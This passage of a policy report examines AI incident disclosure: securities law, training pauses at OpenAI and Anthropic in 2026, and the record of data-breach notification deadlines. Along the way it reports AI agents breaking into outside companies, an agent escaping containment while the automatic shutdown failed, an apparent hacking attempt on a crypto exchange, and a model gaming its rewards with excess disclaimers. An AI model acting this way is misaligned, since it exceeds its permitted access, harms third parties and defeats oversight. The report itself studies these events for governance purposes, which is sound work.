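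The 58 cases in which the listed company had developed the AI system but not deployed it also produced no specific disclosure. That is suggestive for frontier developers, whose customers often run the models, but reclassifying a single case can remove the statistical pattern. The study found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, although with only seven positive cases it could have detected only a very large difference.

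The study was well designed for such a small number of positive results. The authors chose their main analysis in advance. They read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the two bottom rows of the table and found no disclosures their searches missed. The legal consequences category is the weakest, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications.

Still, the results do not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, and some companies may have discussed them in blog posts or press releases, which the study did not search. The database relies on media reports, so it misses most failures that stayed inside a company, and companies are very unlikely to have disclosed those at a higher rate. The study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies. Four firms (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of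 the 307 cases, or 78%, so the results mainly describe a few large technology companies.

General warnings about AI risk have become more common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But investors can read these warnings in many annual reports without learning what has gone wrong.

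### What investor protection can do for public safety

Securities law is much better at punishing false statements than at making companies disclose incidents. Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 to settle the lawsuit over the Google+ fault, 350 times the maximum fine for a first missed report under the state AI laws. A listed developer risks a similar lawsuit if it falsely tells the public that it has suffered no serious incidents. Its executives must also maintain procedures that bring them the information they need for the company's filings. Such procedures might have helped OpenAI connect its early warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. However, they only have to capture information that matters for the filings, which would leave out many control incidents.

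The main limitation is that materiality depends on the size of the company. Californian law treats $1 billion of property damage as one sign of a catastrophe, but that is less than 0.1% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A lawsuit, a ban or a loss of customers could make the same event material, but investors would then learn about the consequences for the company, perhaps long after the damage. As developers become more valuable, they can do more harm to others without a material effect on their own finances.

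A stock-market listing does little to guarantee that the public will hear about an AI security incident. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been subject to American securities law for more than two decades, yet the public learned that Gemini had broken into three companies only after a newspaper asked. The break-ins were probably too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders, though they may have mattered a good deal to the companies affected.

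*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, using its cybersecurity rule as a model. Its examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that require widespread repairs for customers. Such a definition would help investors and make it harder for companies to rely on general warnings. But most of the examples are failures that cost the company or its customers money. An incident in which an AI agent quietly alters a stranger's records might not qualify. If the SEC included such cases regardless of their financial effect, an agency that specialises in financial markets would be running a public-safety system.

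## Should a company have to disclose that it has paused training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or postponed work on their most capable models in 2026 and eventually told the public, at times they chose themselves. For two of the five pauses below, most of the halted work had restarted before outsiders heard about the pause.

| Pause | Began | Lasted | What stopped | Announced | Stage when announced |
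|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training | Late July | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on new models intended for release | 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI, Astra | About 7 August | Unknown | Some training and testing of Astra, then unreleased | 7 August | Just beginning |
| Anthropic, training and tests | Probably around the start of August | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests | 31 August | Mostly over |
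| OpenAI, after an escape | 20 to 25 September | Up to 33 days | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | 25 September | Under way |
| Anthropic, pretraining | November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | 30 November | Under way |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, often with tools, and learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

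### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several overlapping halts, including the pause that made headlines in August. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over by 18 August, but the largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) nevertheless reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet begun.

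The reason for the pause was also hard to determine. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its safety policy committed it to pause development.

Anthropic published its account on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models entered outside systems during tests, it paused outside evaluations of unreleased models' cybersecurity and briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and tools a model practises on. Most of that training had resumed by the announcement, though some environments still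 needed a manual review or better monitoring.

Twelve days before announcing its own pause on 31 August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026). If "several weeks" means at least three, and the pause fell between Anthropic's first incident report on 30 July and the announcement, it was under way when the company took that position. The two statements can be reconciled, since *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes the earlier claim as being about advancing capabilities, whereas Anthropic said it had paused to harden its test environments and add real-time monitoring. But readers in mid-August would have formed a different impression of the company if they had known about the pause.

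OpenAI's next pause followed a new control incident. On 20 September, an agent training on an information-search task reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more safety training instead of resuming that one.

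OpenAI disclosed the incident and the pause together on Friday 25 September, five business days after the escape. This met the shortest target in the misalignment framework it had adopted nine days earlier, even if an employee flagged the case at once. The escape was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it tightened its controls in August, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had restarted training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

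Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five that the company presented as purely precautionary. Ortutay reports that the delay will last beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Rojas adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to safety projects.

None of these pauses stopped a company's whole business. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API kept running during the September halt, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the time it revealed its pause, and that OpenAI was about to release Astra. The author thinks Anthropic had probably finished training Fable 5.1 some time earlier, so the release did not contradict the pause. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline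 that a company has "paused training" unless it specifies which training.

### How a pause differs from an incident

An incident has already happened by the time a reporting duty applies, so the developer can hide it but not undo it. A pause, however, is the company's choice, and a badly designed duty to disclose pauses could lead companies to pause less often, which would work against the law's aim of improving safety.

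A pause may be the only outward sign of a problem that has harmed nobody. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, for instance by adding too many disclaimers to look honest. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. No customer or outside company would have noticed any of this. Anthropic disclosed both episodes on 31 August, four to six months later.

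These findings were useful to anyone who trains similar models, but a company might stop recording findings like these if every entry led to a public announcement.

### What outsiders could do with the news

If a company discloses a pause, rivals can check whether they have the same problem. There is good evidence that rivals do this after incidents, since OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found that its own models had entered outside systems. The evidence that they do so after pauses is weaker. Anthropic knew about the breach well before OpenAI described its pause, and would have learned little more from hearing only that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks. News of a pause is most useful to rivals when no incident has preceded it and the company explains what worried it.

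*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers share the expected start and end dates of a frontier training run, either publicly or in confidence with their home government. Official evaluators could then have staff ready when the model is finished, and security agencies could help protect the run. If developers already filed these dates, they would only need to amend them after a pause, just as they would if chips arrived late. A safety pause would then attract less attention than if it required a special form.

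A disclosure duty would also help outsiders test claims of caution. They cannot currently verify even the length of OpenAI's two-week pause. When Anthropic revealed its August pause, it and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought they were competing to look more attentive to safety. She quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

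The strongest reason to require disclosure is that outsiders could review a company's plan before it restarts training. OpenAI's two-week pause had already ended when it announced its new safeguards on 18 August. An agent escaped 33 days later, and the shutdown mechanism did not work. Nobody outside the company had the chance to review the plan before training resumed. A reviewer might have asked for a live test of the shutdown mechanism, but might equally have missed the problem.

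### Why a duty could backfire

The most serious objection is that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from pausing. Suppose a developer gets a worrying test result and expects a two-week pause to cost $300 million in lost time but save $400 million in later repairs and lawsuits (the figures are invented). It would pause. If it also had to announce the pause, and the announcement would cost it $150 million in lost customers, it would keep training. The objection holds only if announcing a pause hurts the company. If customers and investors reward caution, a duty to announce makes pausing more attractive.

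Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, by 15.9% at the close according to Ortutay, but this is only weak evidence that investors reward such announcements. Selection is also a problem, because companies that can choose will tend to announce the pauses that make them look good. The market might react quite differently to a compulsory notice that a developer had stopped training because it did not understand its model.

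A notice could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Belfield accepts that they could infer release dates and costs from training dates and adjust their own plans. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that learned of the delay early could use those weeks to try to overtake the company, or could relax and take more care itself. This risk is a reason to tell a regulator in confidence, but a weaker reason to oppose disclosure after the pause has ended.

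The opposite danger is that companies announce pauses for publicity. A company could present a chip shortage as a safety pause, or suspend a minor project and take credit for restraint. A voluntary system already allows this. Requiring companies to state the scope, the dates and the condition for restarting would make it harder, provided that somebody could check the answers.

### Pausing together and competition law

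People have proposed coordinated pauses for years, and most of the proposals depend on disclosure, since a company cannot match a pause it does not know about. In March 2023, a widely signed open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Later that year, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more selective scheme, in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume only once adequate precautions were in place.

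A report that Fudan University summarises similarly argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. It proposed a simultaneous, verified suspension across several countries. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary.

Competition law makes this difficult. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to develop AI more slowly than they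 would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs object to agreement among rivals, which is also what section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main provision of American antitrust law, forbids. They don't object to a company that decides by itself to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Executives who say in public that a slowdown would be good have not necessarily agreed to carry one out, and the plaintiffs will probably have to prove that these executives did.

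Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate such discussions or issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption, the Associated Press reported.

Announcing a pause publicly could raise antitrust concerns, depending on the wording. Belfield argues that sharing sensitive information with a government or with everyone, instead of privately with selected competitors, should not raise such concerns. This is right about governments but slightly too confident about the public. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks on a call with stock analysts that the commission regarded as inviting Valassis's only rival to end a price war. A company that announces "We will stop for six weeks if our competitors do" could raise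 a similar suspicion. An announcement such as "We stopped on Monday and will restart when these tests pass" is much safer, particularly if a statute requires the company to report the pause. A confidential notice to a regulator is safer still, because rivals don't see it.

### Telling a safety pause from a routine stop

Training runs stop often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while pretraining its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours, and most of them came from hardware faults. If companies had to report every stop, the regulator would receive mostly trivial reports. Requiring reports only for stops that the company attributes to safety would let its lawyers decide which ones count, and many stops have more than one cause. For example, a company might pause training because the model is cheating, which is both a safety concern and a product flaw.

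A better test is what has to happen before work can restart. Engineers can resume work after a hardware fault once they have replaced the part, but after a safety pause somebody must first decide that a safety or security condition has been met. Companies usually record such conditions internally, so an auditor could check them. A workable definition might therefore cover any decision to halt or postpone the training, testing or internal use of a frontier model for more than seven days, where restarting depends on a safety or security condition. The table applies the three definitions to real cases and one invented case.

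| Case | Any stop longer than a day | Company cites safety | Over seven days, with a safety condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault stops a run for two days (invented) | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its environments, April | Probably not | Yes | Arguable |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
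| Anthropic suspends riskier training, August | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI halts work after the escape, September | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | No, since it had not begun | Yes | Yes |

The word "postpone" matters because a definition limited to training already in progress would exclude the November delay. Whether the April case qualifies is arguable because Anthropic froze changes to the environments, not training as a whole, although it withdrew the faulty environments until staff had fixed them.

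The seven-day minimum would spare companies from reporting every brief stop after a monitoring alert. But a company could evade it by restarting on the sixth day and stopping again on the eighth, so the law would have to count related stops together. A company could also avoid the duty to disclose by never setting a firm start date for a run, which is another reason to have developers file their schedules in advance.

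### What existing rules ask for

The American state laws, the European code and securities law cover pauses only indirectly, if at all, so outside authorities could easily never learn about a precautionary pause like Anthropic's.

Company policies have dealt more with whether to pause than with whether to announce a pause. OpenAI, for example, has committed to stop at the Critical level. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled that promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the same report, a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A developer can therefore notify a government before it tells the public everything, but voluntary notice depends on the company's relations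 with the administration in office.

The closest thing to a shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to assess risks during training, continue only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds, and be open about how they did this. They may keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". A company that stopped training because a model had crossed a threshold would be carrying out the commitments, so it arguably ought to tell its government. However, the commitments are voluntary, and "as appropriate" is very open to interpretation.

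Belfield also pointed to an American executive order that required companies to report some information before training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Amodei's November proposals would give independent evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies. They would probably learn of a pause, and the reasons for it, even if the company gave no notice.

### The pause, the reason or the restart?

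A law could require a company to disclose the pause, the reason for it, or the plan to resume. A notice that a pause has begun, with its scope and expected length, is easy to write because the company already knows these facts. It would let officials ask questions soon after the problem arises and prevent confusion about whether the pause had yet to start or had already ended. On its own, though, the notice might cause alarm without helping anyone act.

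The reason for a pause is more useful to disclose than the pause itself, and more sensitive. When OpenAI explained in September that the escape had exposed a gap in its network restrictions, other developers could check theirs. If the reason is an unrepaired weakness or a capability that rivals lack, the company has good grounds to give the details only to a regulator at first. The company may also not know the full reason yet. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so the escape may not have been the only problem that weekend.

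Notice before a company restarts training would do the most for safety, because outsiders could still influence the decision. OpenAI came close to this in September when it published its conditions for restarting in advance. It promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system again with simulated attacks. It also expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

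A duty to notify the regulator before restarting training could turn into a duty to get its permission. If the regulator could delay a restart for a month, a developer that needed only a two-week pause would face a six-week one, and it might decide not to pause at all. Requiring the company to tell the regulator what has changed and how it tested the change, but not to wait for approval, avoids most of this deterrent. A power to delay the restart is easier to justify after a control incident such as the September escape, because the incident has already shown that the company's safeguards can fail. Using the same power after a purely precautionary pause would put a cautious company at a disadvantage to a rival that had never paused.

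## What have older breach-notification deadlines achieved?

Laws that make companies report data breaches have probably reduced identity theft a little, but it is doubtful whether they have made breaches rarer. Researchers have mostly tested whether having such a law helps. They have done much less to test whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 30-day one, although New York and Illinois have now chosen 72 hours for AI.

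### The main deadlines and where they stand

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Data-protection regulator | 72 hours | becomes aware of the breach | In force; EU governments want 96 hours |
| NIS2 (EU) | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, one more month for a final report | becomes aware of a significant incident | In force through national laws |
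| US state breach laws | People affected, and often the state attorney general | "Without unreasonable delay", or a fixed limit that is commonly 30 to 60 days | discovers the breach, in most states | In force in all 50 states |
| CIRCIA (US) | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays the ransom | Not yet in force |

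The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, does not require a company to report a breach to the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company that does have to report may send the details in stages. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected "without undue delay", but the law sets no deadline in hours for this. NIS2 covers providers of important services such as energy, transport and health care, and focuses more on disruption than on privacy.

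The GDPR deadline may soon increase from 72 hours to 96. The European Commission has proposed that companies report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, within 96 hours and using a common template (Clifford Chance, 2026). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that it keeps the 96 hours. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position by then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

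Europe's data-protection authorities support both the longer deadline and the higher threshold. Their joint board, the EDPB, predicts in its statement *Digital Omnibus* that the changes would greatly reduce paperwork "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". This prediction deserves some weight because the authorities receive the reports and would be giving up a day's warning, but it is based on experience rather than measurement.

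The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) sets a short reporting deadline that had still not taken effect by November 2026. Congress passed the act in 2022 after major attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

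American state laws often require notice without "unreasonable delay" rather than by a fixed deadline. Yahng (2025), in *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock*, points out that courts and scholars have yet to examine properly what that phrase means. Some laws combine a flexible standard with a fixed limit. The federal health-privacy law HIPAA, for instance, allows at most 60 days from discovery, but Mondaq notes that a company can still face penalties for needless delay within the 60 days. State attorneys general are also examining late notices more closely, and Godfrey (2026), in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, warns that the consequences of delay may rival those of the breach itself. The EU AI Act's ban on "undue delay" will probably raise the same problem of interpretation.

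### Have the laws reduced identity theft?

California's breach law took effect in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to track identity theft in each state over several years. They found that disclosure laws cut identity theft by about 6.1% on average. A large effect was unlikely because company data breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known. The rest came from sources such as stolen wallets, which breach notices cannot affect.

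Later research produced less clear-cut results. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used two decades of FTC data to examine which parts of the laws mattered. It compared each state that changed its law with a weighted average of states that had not made the change, chosen to match the state's earlier trend. If the state then diverged from that average, the new provision was the likely reason. The last column of the table below applies the results to a hypothetical state with 10,000 reports of identity theft a year.

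| Provision | Effect on identity-theft reports | Change in the invented state |
|---|---|---|
| The company must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer | 1,000 fewer |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer | 1,000 fewer |
| The company must notify the people affected | About 3% to 5% fewer | 300 to 500 fewer |
| People can sue the company | About 3% to 5% fewer | 300 to 500 fewer |
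| The company must give notice even if it judges the risk to be low | About 5% more | 500 more |

The last row is the best available evidence that over-notification does harm. People who receive many letters about trivial breaches may stop reading them and miss the one that matters. A less worrying explanation is that the data count reports of identity theft, not thefts, and a letter may prompt someone to check an old bank statement, find a fraud and report it. This extra reporting could also make useful laws look less effective than they are.

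In about 30 states, companies need not notify people of a breach that is unlikely to harm them, according to *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* by Vaaler and Greenwood (2023). Their own results were more discouraging than Kesari's. They compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not, using figures from 2005 to 2019. Identity theft fell up to 2010, but they found no significant effect over the whole period.

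This does not necessarily mean that the benefit wore off. Vaaler and Greenwood list 43 of the 51 jurisdictions they studied (the states and the District of Columbia) as having a law by 2010, which left only eight for comparison. The laws also affect companies outside the state that passes them, because they protect residents wherever the company is based. A retailer in a state without a law still had to notify its Californian customers of a breach, and may have notified all its customers. This would make the difference between states with and without laws smaller than the laws' true effect.

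Together, the three studies suggest a modest benefit, which depends on what the law requires and who receives the notice. None of their main results compares short deadlines with long ones.

### Do companies improve their security afterwards?

A duty to report breaches could also prevent them, if companies spent more on security to avoid embarrassment. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* identifies this fear of damage to reputation and sales as the main way the laws are supposed to work, but calls their effectiveness "far from settled".

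Vaaler and Greenwood found that neither the number of recorded breaches nor the number of records lost fell after states passed notification laws, whether or not people could sue. Their figures come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects public information about breaches. These figures are an awkward measure of prevention because the laws also affect how many breaches become public. If the real number of breaches fell by a fifth while the share that companies disclosed rose by a quarter, the recorded number would not change.

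Evidence from investors is more encouraging. The Atlantic Council cites research by Musaib Ashraf and Jayanthi Sunder to support its view that disclosure duties can lead companies to invest more in security and reduce later risk. Ashraf and Sunder also used the states' different starting dates, and found that shareholders' risk fell after the laws took effect. This suggests that managers did something useful, although investors' perception of risk is only indirect evidence of better security. An earlier study that Kesari cites found that the share prices of breached companies dipped slightly and soon recovered, so the penalty managers were supposed to fear may have been small.

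Kesari doubts that companies' concern for their reputations explains much of the benefit of breach-notification laws. The effects of the most helpful provisions were consistent with people protecting themselves after a breach, while provisions meant to shame companies may have been counterproductive. Kesari also thinks market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role in investigating them.

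### Companies can choose when they "discovered" a breach

A deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason to discover incidents late. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) looked for signs that they do in 250 material incidents from 2010 to 2021. Companies had reported a discovery date for each, mostly to comply with state breach laws.

Outsiders can't directly see when a company learned of a breach, but they can look for clues in share sales by its executives and other insiders. Lin and She found that insider sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery date, then returned to normal. The rise was much greater than at similar companies in the same industry that had no incident. Unusual sales preceded 24% of the incidents, or about 60. Insiders could hardly have reacted to a breach that nobody had discovered,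 so some of the reported dates were probably wrong.

The sales were fairly small, averaging about $1 million, and avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days, or about $48,000. The false dates matter more than the profits. They were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a disclosure deadline, and less common when the company had strong internal controls or a high risk of being sued. The suspicious companies also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail. They seem to have used the extra days to fix the problem and prepare a better account of it.

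A false discovery date can make a late notice appear on time. Suppose a company with a 30-day deadline learns of a breach on 1 June, records the discovery date as 11 June and notifies its customers on 11 July. The company appears to have met the deadline, but its customers have waited 40 days. Cutting the deadline to 15 days would get them notified sooner if the company still gave 11 June as the discovery date, but the company might be tempted to give a later one.

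Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley (2019) studied options on the shares of companies that were about to announce a breach. They found unusually heavy trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, compared with similar companies that had no breach to announce. Somebody seems to have known about the breaches beforehand, though whether it was an employee, an adviser or the hacker can't be determined from option prices. A confidential report to a regulator does not prevent such trading, which remains profitable until the public learns of the breach.

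Public filings can also come too early. After the SEC's four-day rule for material incidents took effect in December 2023, several companies used the new form for incidents they had not yet found to be material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, asked them to use a different form for those incidents so that investors could tell which ones were material.

### The case for short deadlines and the case for long ones

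The argument for fast disclosure is that other people can act on the warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* describes a race in which companies with the same weakness have to repair it before attackers reach them. Someone whose bank details have leaked similarly has to act before a thief uses them. A 60-day limit is far too long for either purpose, and its defenders can only hope that companies will disclose sooner.

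Companies reply that a short deadline produces reports of little value. The early months of the GDPR gave some support to this view. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at Britain's data-protection regulator, said that about 500 organisations a week were calling its breach line. Roughly a third of them turned out not to have a reportable breach, though a phone call was an easy way to find out. Dipple-Johnstone also complained of incomplete reports, and had to remind companies that the 72-hour deadline did not count only working hours.

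Some of this was probably confusion about a new law, which would fade with experience. The GDPR also addresses part of the complaint by letting organizations report in stages. The claim that reporting takes staff away from containing the breach is harder to assess. It is plausible for a small firm with two security specialists, but much less so for a company that can ask a lawyer to write the first notice.

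Long deadlines do not guarantee good reports either. The companies Lin and She considered suspicious gave more detail about their repairs, but may have lied about the date, the most basic fact in the report. An incomplete report with the right date seems better than a polished one with the wrong date, particularly if the regulator wants to know how long the victims were exposed.

Industry's strongest complaint is about how many reports are required, rather than how quickly they are due. Healey cites the US government's count of 13 reporting forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 federal agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three accept another agency's form. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a utility may have to report a single incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Forthcoming rules for federal contractors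 will add another 72-hour reporting requirement, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). India's deadline is shorter, at six hours.

Extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours would achieve little for an organisation that must also report under NIS2. Suppose a large European hospital discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that an AI agent has copied its patients' contact details and disrupted its appointments. It must send a NIS2 warning by noon on Tuesday, a fuller NIS2 notice and a GDPR notification by noon on Thursday, and a final NIS2 report in early April. A 96-hour GDPR deadline would let the hospital send the GDPR notification on Friday, but the NIS2 deadlines would stay the same. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* makes the same point about companies that would face a 24-hour deadline under NIS2 and a 96-hour deadline under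 the GDPR, and reports that the data-protection authorities want more harmonisation.

A single form that satisfied both laws would save the hospital more work than an extra day would. The Commission proposed one EU-wide entry point for reports, but the member states prefer one in each country, plus an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). National entry points would help a hospital whose patients are all in one country, but a company that operates in ten might still have to deal with ten national systems. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), but companies can't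 check this until the White House releases the text.

Governments also waste time after they receive a report. The Heritage Foundation complains that restrictions on sharing information within the American government often delay the use of that information. As the Medicare case showed, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if the warning then takes days to reach the right official.

### What carries over to AI

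The percentages from these studies do not apply to frontier developers. They describe thousands of companies and one crime, identity theft, which many AI incidents do not involve. An agent that alters delivery records or probes a government website may never touch personal data, in which case most of the older laws would not cover the incident.

The finding about self-protection also applies to AI incidents with an identifiable victim who can act on a warning. Theft of model weights is different because nobody knows whom the thief might later attack, so only authorities and perhaps other developers could make much use of a warning.

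The older laws also contain a duty that the new AI laws lack. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. Lawmakers recognised that the company can't meet its own 72-hour deadline if its supplier doesn't report the breach. The hospital in the invented case has the same difficulty, since none of its deadlines starts until it notices the intrusion, and the developer may notice first. But the developer is not the hospital's supplier, so this part of the GDPR does not help.

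Kesari's result on regulators supports reporting to a public authority as well as to victims. However, the state regulators in that study could investigate companies and recover money for consumers, so an AI office that only stores reports is unlikely to bring the same benefit.

Over-notification would look different with AI developers. The public is unlikely to tire of letters from a handful of companies, and a regulator could telephone each one. But even a few companies could generate many reports if their agents misbehave often. OpenAI's review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion covered billions of runs. If one run in ten million involved a minor breach of limits, each billion runs would produce 100 reports. Disclosure rules would therefore need a filter for trivial cases even if they covered very few companies.

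Lin and She's finding about false discovery dates is the most directly relevant to AI. A frontier developer has even more control over the date than an ordinary company with a data breach, because outsiders may never learn of the incident and staff can disagree honestly about when odd behaviour became an incident. Under a strict deadline, a less candid company than OpenAI could have described the signs its staff saw in May, before the Hugging Face breach, as research observations and counted the deadline from July. But developers' systems, unlike most companies', record an agent's actions in detail, so an inspector with access to those logs could often reconstruct what staff could have known and when.

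Researchers will also find it hard to study AI laws the way they have studied breach laws. The same few developers are subject to the rules in California, New York and Illinois, and are unlikely to train their staff differently for each state. There will be no large group of similar developers not subject to the rules to compare them with, so the evidence will have to come from individual cases with well-documented dates.

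In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents rather than data protection. The worst accidents in those fields could also kill thousands of people within months. Under Ortega's proposal, before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and an amateur then used the model to do so, the developer would have to report it even if no damage followed.

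This trigger suits AI better than one based on the loss of personal data, and it would capture near misses that the American state laws ignore. But it covers only models released to the public, so it would miss the many 2026 incidents that happened in training or testing. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such arguments for internal use too. The 24-hour limit rests on an analogy with other dangerous industries. The analogy is a reasonable guide to which events deserve urgent attention, but it is not evidence that 24 hours works better than 72.

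## Does early disclosure help attackers?

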